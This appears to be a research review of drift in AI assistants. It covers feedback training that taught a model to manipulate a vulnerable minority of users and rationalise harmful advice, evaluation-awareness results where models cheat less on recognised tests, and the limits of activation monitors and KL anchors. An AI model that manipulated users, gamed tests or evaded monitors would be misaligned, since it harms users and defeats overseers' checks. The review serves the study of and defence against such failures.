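Asking the model for its reasons was not a reliable check either. When the researchers told it to reason privately before answering, it occasionally wrote that it was exploiting a user's weakness, but much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, then concluded that the doctors were wrong. The training had not included written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding the answers alone. However, the researchers got such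 detailed explanations only with an extreme prompt that repeatedly asked the model to question its motives, and the explanations may not reflect how it chose its answers.

### How far the results apply

The users in these experiments were language models, and nobody knows how many real people would reward the same answers. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. Some people want approval, others judge an answer before its consequences appear, and nobody can penalise an error they can't see. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. That study makes the general mechanism more believable, but it did not involve targeting a vulnerable minority.

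The simulated feedback was also unusually clear. A language model rated every conversation, and gameable users consistently rewarded approval of their harmful plans. Real feedback, like the hearts on Meta AI's answers, is sparse and inconsistent. A developer would therefore need far more conversations to train the same behavior into a model, but a large company has that many.

The settings were also artificial in that the booking system always failed and the risky actions always led to a pleasant experience. The researchers concede this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. Their results support that narrower conclusion, but a company can't use them to estimate what share of its users are in danger.

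Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024. The researchers found similar increases in harm with three versions of another open model, Gemma 2, the largest of which, at 27 billion parameters, is more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B. Today's leading models might resist such training better, or they might be better at recognising whom to flatter. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their own attempt with conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to support this, and harm did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations.

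Users can also cause harm by giving bad feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a few malicious users can make a model spread false information to everyone only by rating its answers. A developer therefore has to watch for this kind of attack, as well as for a model that learns to exploit a small group of users.

### A small model that learns from users every night

The experiments by Williams and colleagues ended when approval stopped rising. Kongsilp studied what happens when training continues for weeks or months. A small language model did 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training changed only a small add-on to the model and reused recent examples to limit forgetting. The 127 runs lasted up to a year.

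Most of these experiments took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The runs differed mainly in how the system chose which attempts to learn from. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new tasks after two weeks. Before training, the model scored about 13.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
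|---|---|---|
| True outcome of the purchase | Plain | 63 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 |
| Model's own judgement | Plain | 27 |
| Model's own judgement, with the user's words | Plain | 23 |
| First reaction reader | Plain | 40 |
| Second reaction reader | Realistic | 23 |
| Third reaction reader | Realistic | 45 |
| No training | Plain | 14 |

The plain users either said nothing or used a fixed sentence for each outcome. The realistic users could also be vague, give up politely or move on without comment. A separate model, called the reaction reader, interprets what the user said. It never changes during a run, so the shopping model can't influence how it is judged.

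Runs that relied on the model's own judgement improved quickly and then declined. When the model judged itself without the user's words, the average score was 55 after one week and 27 after two. In the year-long runs, the model used the user's words to help judge itself. The score in these runs peaked at about 52 on day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A run that learned from true outcomes was still at 61 after a year.

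The second reaction reader mistook polite thanks for success, so Kongsilp built a third, which first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict and ignores the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, the third reader misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of the five runs with the third reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

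Keeping failures out of the training examples seems to explain much of the difference in results. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every run began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never accepted any examples.

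The four successful runs with the third reader fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their examples were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more in the runs that used true outcomes. Having so few examples may explain the decline, but some runs with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. A run that used true outcomes but learned from only two attempts a day could settle the question, but Kongsilp did not test one.

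The skill in the shop was also very simple. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks, and after two weeks of learning from true outcomes it did so in 99%. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A collapsed model had mostly stopped buying anything, so these scores may be weak evidence about a subtler skill such as giving good advice.

The customer-service test, in which customers thanked the model for failures they could not see, used harder tasks. The larger of the two models studied, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks before training and 4% after a month of learning from customers' reactions. When it learned from true outcomes instead, its overall score also fell, to 13%. About three-quarters of the correct examples it learned from in that condition concerned airline bookings, where it succeeded most often. Its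 airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone problems, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The size of these changes is uncertain because the tests were small and each condition had three runs.

The comparison between judges is not perfectly fair, because when a judge other than the true outcome rejected a purchase in the shop, the model could try again and learn from the difference between the two attempts. Kongsilp also designed the shop's users and built the third reader after seeing the second one fail with those users. Larger models may judge their own work better.

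Kongsilp recommends trusting users' verdicts only when the users can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where possible. Another suggestion is to learn from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because people who are too polite to complain may still do these things.

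## Tracking an assistant's behaviour from outside and inside

Slow drift becomes visible only when someone checks the same thing repeatedly, as OpenAI did when it counted goblins across versions. Vasilyev (2026) did this from outside in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, using the same chat windows as any other user. The study covered Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, with Opus at two effort settings.

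### The same questions for 30 days

From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked each chatbot to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations for their long-term effect on the country, from −5 to +5. The chatbots also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Vasilyev gave each list to each chatbot twice a day, the second time straight after the first and in a fresh chat.

The two runs on one day measure the noise, meaning how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If a chatbot scores an action +2 in one run and +3 in the next, the difference is 1. Averaged over all the actions and days, this difference was 0.27 to 0.39 for Gemini and the Claude settings and 0.55 for Mistral. Vasilyev then compared answers from different days in the same way and called the average difference drift. That figure still includes the noise, so it should be judged by how far it exceeds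 the same-day difference.

Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. Vasilyev attributes most of this to the order of the list, which changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day. Only same-day runs therefore had identical prompts. One more day of news is very unlikely to change the verdict on a decision made years ago, and the extra difference appeared in every chatbot. Shuffling the list separately for each run would have shown whether the order was responsible.

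After that first jump, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days. Answers given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini, Sonnet and the two Opus settings, and most of that was noise and reshuffling. Different chatbots asked on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching chatbot changed a judgement more than waiting 25 days did. The exception was the two Opus settings, which differed from each other by only 0.38 points.

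The slow growth could reflect news, since the chatbots could search the web and these were the weeks before the midterm elections. It could also come from providers sending questions to different models on different days, or updating a model without saying so. The growth was smaller or absent for the hypothetical reforms, which fits the news explanation, though their shorter scale also leaves less room for change. An assistant that revises its answer because of new facts hasn't drifted in the sense used here. These questions also have no agreed right answers, so the study can show that judgements changed but not that they got worse.

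The measure can also miss a real shift. Suppose a chatbot scores an action 2 or 3 with equal probability, so that two runs differ by 0.5 on average. If it later gives a 3 in 60% of runs, its average score rises by 0.1, but answers from before and after the change still differ by 0.5 on average. Daily average scores would show this shift, and Vasilyev used them to find three changes in the services themselves.

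- On six days, Sonnet 5 reported that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it expected less from the reforms, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
- Mistral moved the account to a new interface on 27 September. The chatbot's comments on the actions became almost three times as long, and its average confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.
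- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 became more neutral. At the higher effort setting, the share of actions it scored as zero rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. Nothing in the interface, the published system prompt or the model's answers about itself revealed the change, and its cause is unknown.

Mistral's change also shows that averaging can make a sudden change look gradual. The average difference between the model's answers and its earlier ones rose steadily from 0.67 to about 1.0 as the number of days between them grew, mostly because longer gaps were more likely to include 27 September, when the change happened.

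### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Critics objected that people were misreading changed behaviour in such results as lost ability. The detailed figures support them. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, or not prime, based on the sum of two figures in the paper, though the paper gives their total as 99.7%. A chatbot that always answers "composite" scores about 50% on this test, but it would score 100% on a test with only composite numbers and zero on a test with only primes.

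The March version did well only because it worked through the problem step by step, as the prompt asked. Without that request it scored 59.6%. The June version didn't follow the request, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. GPT-4 had stopped following an instruction, and the test can't show whether it could still have found the primes if it had written out the steps. Chen and colleagues suggested that weaker instruction-following was a common factor behind many of the changes. Whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or stopped following an instruction made no difference to a business whose prompt had stopped working, but it matters to an engineer who has to fix the problem.

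Tests of sycophancy can have the same problem. If every business plan in a test is bad, an assistant that criticises everything will get a perfect score, so the test needs good plans as well.

Later studies have tested models more often. Vasilyev describes one by Cen and colleagues (2025), who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found gradual drift as well as abrupt steps, only some of which matched known updates. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right and more hedging. But Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that studies of deployed models have not reported how small a change they could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of "no drift" is hard to interpret.

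### A sound tracking procedure

A developer should ask every version the same questions, several times each. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, each in six wordings, and added 35 harmful requests from a standard test. The questions for one trait, self-interest, tested whether a model turns down more resources or access than its task needs. Every model answered the full set twice. On self-interest, two samples from the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a developer who tested only once before an update and once after could mistake a difference of that size for drift.

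Another language model usually grades the answers, and this judge must stay the same throughout. If the developer replaces it with a stricter one, the assistant will seem to have changed. People should also grade a sample of the answers. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it graded 600 answers again, and agreed with reviewers on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. But the human check was limited, because Kaplan graded only 20 answers and the other reviewer was an AI assistant. As with models that score counselling sessions, a constant bias does little harm, but a judge that can't recognise a behaviour, such as subtle flattery, won't detect an increase in it.

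One overall score can hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the total across seven traits did not change, although two of the traits clearly shifted. The developer also needs to split results by type of user, because the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to harm the 2% of users who rewarded it. A random sample of 800 conversations would contain about 16 from such a group, far too few to measure drift. The developer would have to write several hundred questions for that group and include the stored notes or earlier messages that reveal who the user is.

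Some test questions should stay hidden from the people who train the assistant. Otherwise, the trainers may tune it to the test without meaning to, or the questions may end up in the training data. If scores improve on the known questions but not on the hidden ones, the improvement probably won't carry over to real conversations.

The developer should also decide in advance how large a change will trigger an investigation and how large a change will stop a release, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. A developer that checks 20 traits every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a week even if nothing has changed, so the sensible response to a first alarm is to repeat the test with new questions.

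### Telling a shift from noise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has made its assistant more likely to endorse flawed business plans, and has decided to investigate any rise of 3 percentage points or more. The developer writes 200 questions and asks each version every question five times. The old version endorses the plan in 100 of its 1,000 answers and the new one in 130, a rise of 3 points.

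The standard error of this difference measures how far chance might have moved it. Five answers to the same question tend to agree, so they provide less information than answers to five different questions. The developer should therefore work out the change for each of the 200 questions and use the variation in those changes to estimate the standard error. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 30 ÷ √200, or 2.1 points, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 7.2. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points, and the rise would normally count as real because it is more than twice that.

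| Questions | Standard error | Plausible range for an observed 3-point rise | Smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | −5.3 to 11.3 | 11.9 |
| 200 | 2.1 | −1.2 to 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 800 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 3.0 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the last column is 2.8 times the standard error, as in Kaplan's method. The developer needs about 800 questions to detect the change it cares about. Asking the original 200 more often would help less, because much of the variation comes from differences in how the update affects each question. A better judge would probably help less too, since the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's tests.

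Kaplan's 30 questions per trait could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the same answer, but in models whose answers varied more, the change had to reach 6.5 to 11 points.

### Directions inside the model

A developer can also look inside the model. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2025, a group that included Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, directions in these activations that correspond to traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits they studied: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

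To find the direction for sycophancy, researchers prompt the model to flatter in some conversations and to be candid in others, and record the activations in both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines the persona vector as the difference between the average activations in the two sets. If a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it is candid, the difference would be (2, 0), so only the first activation would matter for sycophancy. An update that moved the model's average on neutral questions from (1.5, 1) to (2.1, 1.8) would then move it 0.6 towards sycophancy, regardless of the change in the second activation.

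*Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors predicted how narrow training would change a model's personality, and could also be used to control the change. Adding a trait's vector to the model's activations brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. This is good evidence that the vector helps produce the behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

### How well internal readings predict behaviour

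*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such readings can detect emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained four small open models on harmful and harmless data and measured seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, every ten training steps. They used some of the runs to fit a statistical model relating these readings to bad behaviour, then tested it on 468 saved versions from training data not used in the fitting. By their definition, 217 of these versions were dangerous.

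This monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%. One reason to use several directions is that harmless training also moves a model. In a separate comparison, a model trained on harmless advice about extreme sports moved 72% as far as the same model trained on dangerous advice, but hardly ever misbehaved.

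The monitor seldom gave early warning. In 24 runs that turned dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same time in 16 and afterwards in four. But reading activations on 115 short prompts takes far fewer resources than generating and grading answers after every few steps of training, so a developer could run the full behavioural tests only when the monitor raises an alarm.

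The results may not apply to the cases of drift in ChatGPT. Nghiem and colleagues trained their models on example answers and did not test reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's rewards favoured flattery and goblins. They also predicted general misbehaviour, so their figures don't show how well a sycophancy direction predicts sycophancy. The monitor also could not reliably detect problems in models that were misaligned at the start, which is a serious weakness for tracking a long series of updates that may have begun from a bad version.

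Monitors can also go out of date. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning often leaves the signal in the model but shifts its direction, so an old monitor measures the wrong thing with no visible sign of failure. Developers should recheck a monitor whenever they change a model's weights. Sometimes they can realign it with little effort and no new labels.

Researchers also have to name a trait before they can find its direction, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to extract a vector for goblins.

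### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan compared the two approaches by training models on medical advice and varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and operators can switch this off. The table shows how much more or less often it answered the self-interest questions correctly than a model trained only on correct advice.

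| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful advice appeared normal with reasoning on but did 30 points worse with reasoning off. The internal readings had shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice, so they revealed a change that the standard test missed.

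The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so the model was not writing bad intentions in its reasoning and hiding them in its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still seemed to hide about half as much of the drift as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of this estimate. These results are a reason to test assistants with reasoning on and off, because operators often shorten or disable it to save money. Kaplan studied only two small models and caused the drift on purpose, so nobody knows how much drift of this kind ordinary updates leave in larger models.

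### Screening data and limiting change

Persona vectors can also help before and during training. A developer can screen a set of example answers by checking whether they lie further along the sycophancy direction than the answers the model would have given. Kaplan describes a related tool, CANARY (Parekh, 2026), which detects harmful training data from changes in a model's internal state. According to its developer, when less than 7.5% of a model's training data was harmful, nobody could tell from the model's answers. If so, screening could catch material whose effects a behavioural test would miss.

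Researchers use preventative steering to limit change during training. They add the sycophancy vector to the activations while the model trains on data that might teach it to flatter. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change much to produce it. The researchers then remove the vector, and the model should be less sycophantic than it would have been without the steering.

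Researchers had recommended preventative persona steering because it preserves a model's score on a broad test of knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the method to prevent sycophancy and hallucination in three models also changed how they refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. A developer who used it to prevent sycophancy would therefore need to test refusals again.

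### Models that suspect a test

Scheduled tests rely on the assumption that an assistant behaves the same way in tests as it does with users, and that assumption has become weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests, that AI systems are losing several properties that make monitoring possible. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, writes that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

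A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Naming the wrong purpose had the opposite effect to naming the right one.

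But a newer model did respond to a general warning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because a line about measuring behaviour reveals some of the test's purpose.

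The effect would largely cancel out in a developer's comparison of versions if every version suspected a test equally often, but not if later versions suspected one more often. Suppose an assistant cheats on 40% of tasks when it suspects nothing and on 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20% of the time, it will cheat on 33% of the test tasks. If the next version suspects a test 90% of the time and is otherwise identical, it will cheat on 8.5%. The developer would measure a large improvement even though users would see no change.

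Supervisors have a similar problem when therapists choose which recorded session to send in, as they did in the trial by Miller and colleagues. An assistant can't choose which conversations a developer examines, so it is more like a therapist who follows the protocol only when the recorder is running. Supervisors can address both problems by recording every session and scoring a few at random.

The nearest equivalent for an assistant is to use real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes having a new model, before its release, continue users' past conversations with identifying details removed. The model then receives the kind of messages it will get in use, with fewer signs that it is being tested. But real conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see them.

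## Experiments on holding a retrained model near its standard

Repeated tests can detect drift only after training has changed the assistant, so developers also use anchors, which limit the change during training. A widely used anchor is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version that the developer considers sound.

### The penalty for leaving a reference model

With this penalty, training looks for the model with the highest value of

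average reward − β × *D*.

The reward is the score the developer's system gives an answer. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the answers the new model gives. *D* is zero if the two models answer in exactly the same way. The developer chooses β (beta), the penalty for each unit of divergence.

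*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the well-known solution. For any one prompt, the best model gives answer *y* with probability

*P*(*y*) = *P*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*.

*P*₀(*y*) is the reference model's probability of giving the answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward, and exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

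Suppose a user shows an assistant a poor business plan, and the assistant can give only a flattering answer or a candid one. The reference model flatters 10% of the time, the flattering answer's reward is 1 higher, and β is 1. The formula changes the ratio of flattering to candid answers from 1:9 to 2.72:9, so the new model flatters about 23% of the time. Flattering more often would increase the reward, but it would increase the penalty by more. If the developer trains the model again with the same reward and the same reference, the rate stays at 23%.

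The penalty also limits improvements. If the candid answer had the higher reward, flattery would fall only from 10% to about 4%. The choice of reference model therefore matters. A penalty tied to the March version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored after the April update, would have helped preserve the sycophancy that Altman had already complained about.

A small *D* can also be misleading because it is an average over all prompts. Suppose a chatbot's rate of harmful answers rises from 5% to 100% among the 2% of users who reward them, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 3.0 for those users but only 0.06 overall, which is less than the 0.07 in the flattery example. A strong penalty would still restrain this change because it applies to each prompt, but a developer who watched only the average would probably miss the change.

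### When the reference moves with the model

A developer who regularly retrains an assistant has to choose a reference for each round. The table continues the flattery example for three rounds, first with the original model as the reference every time, then with the model from the previous round.

| Round | Flattery with a fixed reference | Flattery with a moving reference | Divergence from the moving reference | Divergence of that model from the original |
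|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 23% | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 23% | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With a moving reference, the model is penalized only for its latest step. The divergences of the three steps add up to about 0.31, but the final model's divergence from the original is 1.00. After two more rounds, the model would flatter 94% of the time, and no single round would have looked much worse than the first.

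*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the general rule that *k* rounds with a moving reference have the same result as one round with the penalty β divided by *k*. Three rounds at a β of 1 therefore allow as much change as one round at a β of 1/3. The proof assumes that the reward stays the same and that each round reaches its best possible result. Real training usually stops earlier, so the steps would be smaller, but they could still add up.

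*TPMM-DPO* (2026) considers a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then uses the trained model as the reference for the next round. If some of the preferences are wrong, the bias they cause becomes part of that reference and may grow.

Comparing a retrained model with a reference that is also updated is like having a supervisor who drifts along with the therapist. Each month the supervisor compares the therapist's work with what they have both come to accept and finds only a small difference.

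A fixed reference offers little protection if the penalty is too weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the model moves further from a frozen reference and its score on a separate test falls. This typically happens between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a β of at least 0.001. For developers who want to preserve the original model's abilities, it recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier. In the flattery example, a β of 0.001 would allow the model to flatter almost every time if training ran for long enough. Rewards and training lengths vary, but a penalty that small probably does more to slow drift than to limit how far the model eventually drifts.

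Developers may still have good reasons to move the reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that the penalty can become enormous when the reference model hardly ever gives the answer the developer wants. Suppose it gives that answer once in 10,000 tries. With a β of 1 and a fixed reference, the answer's reward would have to exceed the alternative's by 11.4 to raise its frequency to 90%. With a moving reference and a reward difference of 1, twelve rounds would be enough, so a model can learn a rare skill in the same way that flattery can spread.

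A moving reference can also give better results than the formula suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that resetting the reference and lowering β had similar effects on the training score, as the formula predicts. But the models trained with resets did significantly better on the true reward, which the training score was meant to approximate. Results therefore depend on how the model changes during training, as well as on how much total change the penalty allows.

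According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the training methods for Kimi K1.5 and K2, two Chinese models, use the current model as the reference, while several other methods keep a fixed one. Meta takes an intermediate approach with its social chatbots, using a running average as the reference. A developer who needs a moving reference for training can still measure how far each new version has diverged from the last one that people checked thoroughly, and investigate when the divergence becomes large.

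### What it costs to limit drift

An anchor that prevents unwanted changes may also limit how capable a model can become. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a version of this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They consider training that rewards only a correct final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. They call a model's movement away from ordinary human language "language drift". One of their examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

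They measure language drift as the divergence between what people would write and what the model writes, and prove three theorems:

- Training that rewards only correct answers sets no upper limit on language drift.
- Training on a fixed set of examples does set a limit, because it pulls the model towards a target that doesn't move.
- Whatever limit a developer places on language drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward.

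The third theorem holds because the model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of giving those answers approaches zero. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.43 for a model that is right 99% of the time, 0.88 at 99.9%, and 1.34 at 99.99%. A developer who capped the divergence at 0.43 would give up some reward, but at most one percentage point of accuracy.

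The theorem therefore proves that a tradeoff exists but not how large it is, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. It also doesn't prove that the reasoning must become hard to read. The model in this example diverges from people only by making fewer mistakes, and it could explain every answer in plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if most people get a problem wrong, a model that pairs those people's usual reasoning with the right answer must be using words in a new sense. But the model could instead learn to reason like the few people who get it right. Their conclusion that readable reasoning can't be improved without harming performance is stronger than the theorem supports.

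There is some practical evidence that keeping a model's reasoning readable can lower its performance. When the developers of DeepSeek-R1 added a penalty to stop the model from switching languages in its reasoning, the text became easier to read but performance fell. Jose (2025) found that removing the illegible parts of leading models' reasoning made their performance considerably worse, so the models seem to make some use of text that people can't follow.

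These results concern rewards for correct answers, which developers generally want to maximise. When a reward favours something unwanted, the anchor is meant to stop the model from getting all of it. An assistant held at 23% flattery misses most of the reward it could get by flattering everyone, and users are better off.

### Experiments on readable reasoning

Sullivan and Koller also compared the two kinds of training on three small base models, using a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with a reward for correct answers and five times on worked solutions. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to from parts of the reasoning, without the question. A negative number in the last column means the reward-trained model's reasoning was less readable by this measure than that of the model trained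 on worked solutions.

| Model | Correct before training | After training on reward | After training on worked solutions | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Training on reward made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less readable than training on worked solutions did, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The reward-trained versions of these two models were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the versions trained on worked solutions were, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. With Qwen, the reward-trained versions followed one another's reasoning better.

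Qwen had less to learn. Before training, it gave a correct first answer to another 41% of the problems but then kept writing new questions, so the scoring didn't count those answers. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift arises when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems, not when it only has to use an ability it already has.

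This explanation is plausible, but only one of the three models represents the easy case, and Qwen may differ from the others in further ways. The models trained on worked solutions had readable text to copy, so their advantage isn't surprising. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the drift was milder than the worst examples from leading models. The experiments did not test the third theorem, so they don't show what would be lost by limiting drift.

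Keeping written reasoning readable may also become less useful as models rely on it less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more work into methods that examine a model's internal activity directly, as persona vectors do.

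### Training a model on its own answers

Rewarding correct answers can change a model less than training it on examples does, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers and others on example answers. They then tested abilities the new training had not covered, such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions.

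The versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities as they improved at the new task. Those trained on examples could also learn the task, but they lost much of their earlier ability. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even a small improvement from training on examples came with a sharp fall in other abilities. An experiment with a robot that learned to pick up a can gave a similar result.

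The best predictor of forgetting was how far the retrained model diverged from the original on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this most closely in a small image network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing, which it had also learned to classify. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, where divergence is harder to estimate, divergence explained 71%.

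Reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to the original than training on examples does, because the model learns from answers it already gives. Suppose a network tends to answer "4" to pictures of even digits. Rewarding any even digit makes that answer more likely, whereas training on a set of examples might teach the network to answer "8" instead. Both answers would be correct, but learning to answer "8" requires a larger change.

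Two further experiments support this explanation. The first compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own answers preserved earlier abilities better, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. The second trained the image network on examples chosen to require as little divergence as possible, and the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Training on examples is therefore not harmful in itself. A developer could reduce forgetting by choosing examples close to what the model would have written.

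These results mostly concern abilities, and a model can keep its knowledge of history while becoming more sycophantic. Reinforcement learning also keeps a model close to the original only in comparison with other models that would earn a high reward. If the reward favours flattery, the nearest model that scores well will still flatter. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for the GPT-4o update and for the Nerdy personality, and neither the flattery nor the goblins was far from what the models already did.

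Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the relationship between divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models, or why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others. They also trained each language model on one new task, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-4o five major updates in about a year. A small amount of forgetting in each update could add up.

### Mixing in earlier examples

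Developers can also mix examples from earlier training into each new round, a method called rehearsal or replay. For example, a developer training an assistant to write better code could include earlier examples of honest feedback on business plans. Unlike a divergence penalty, rehearsal lets the developer choose which behaviours to protect.

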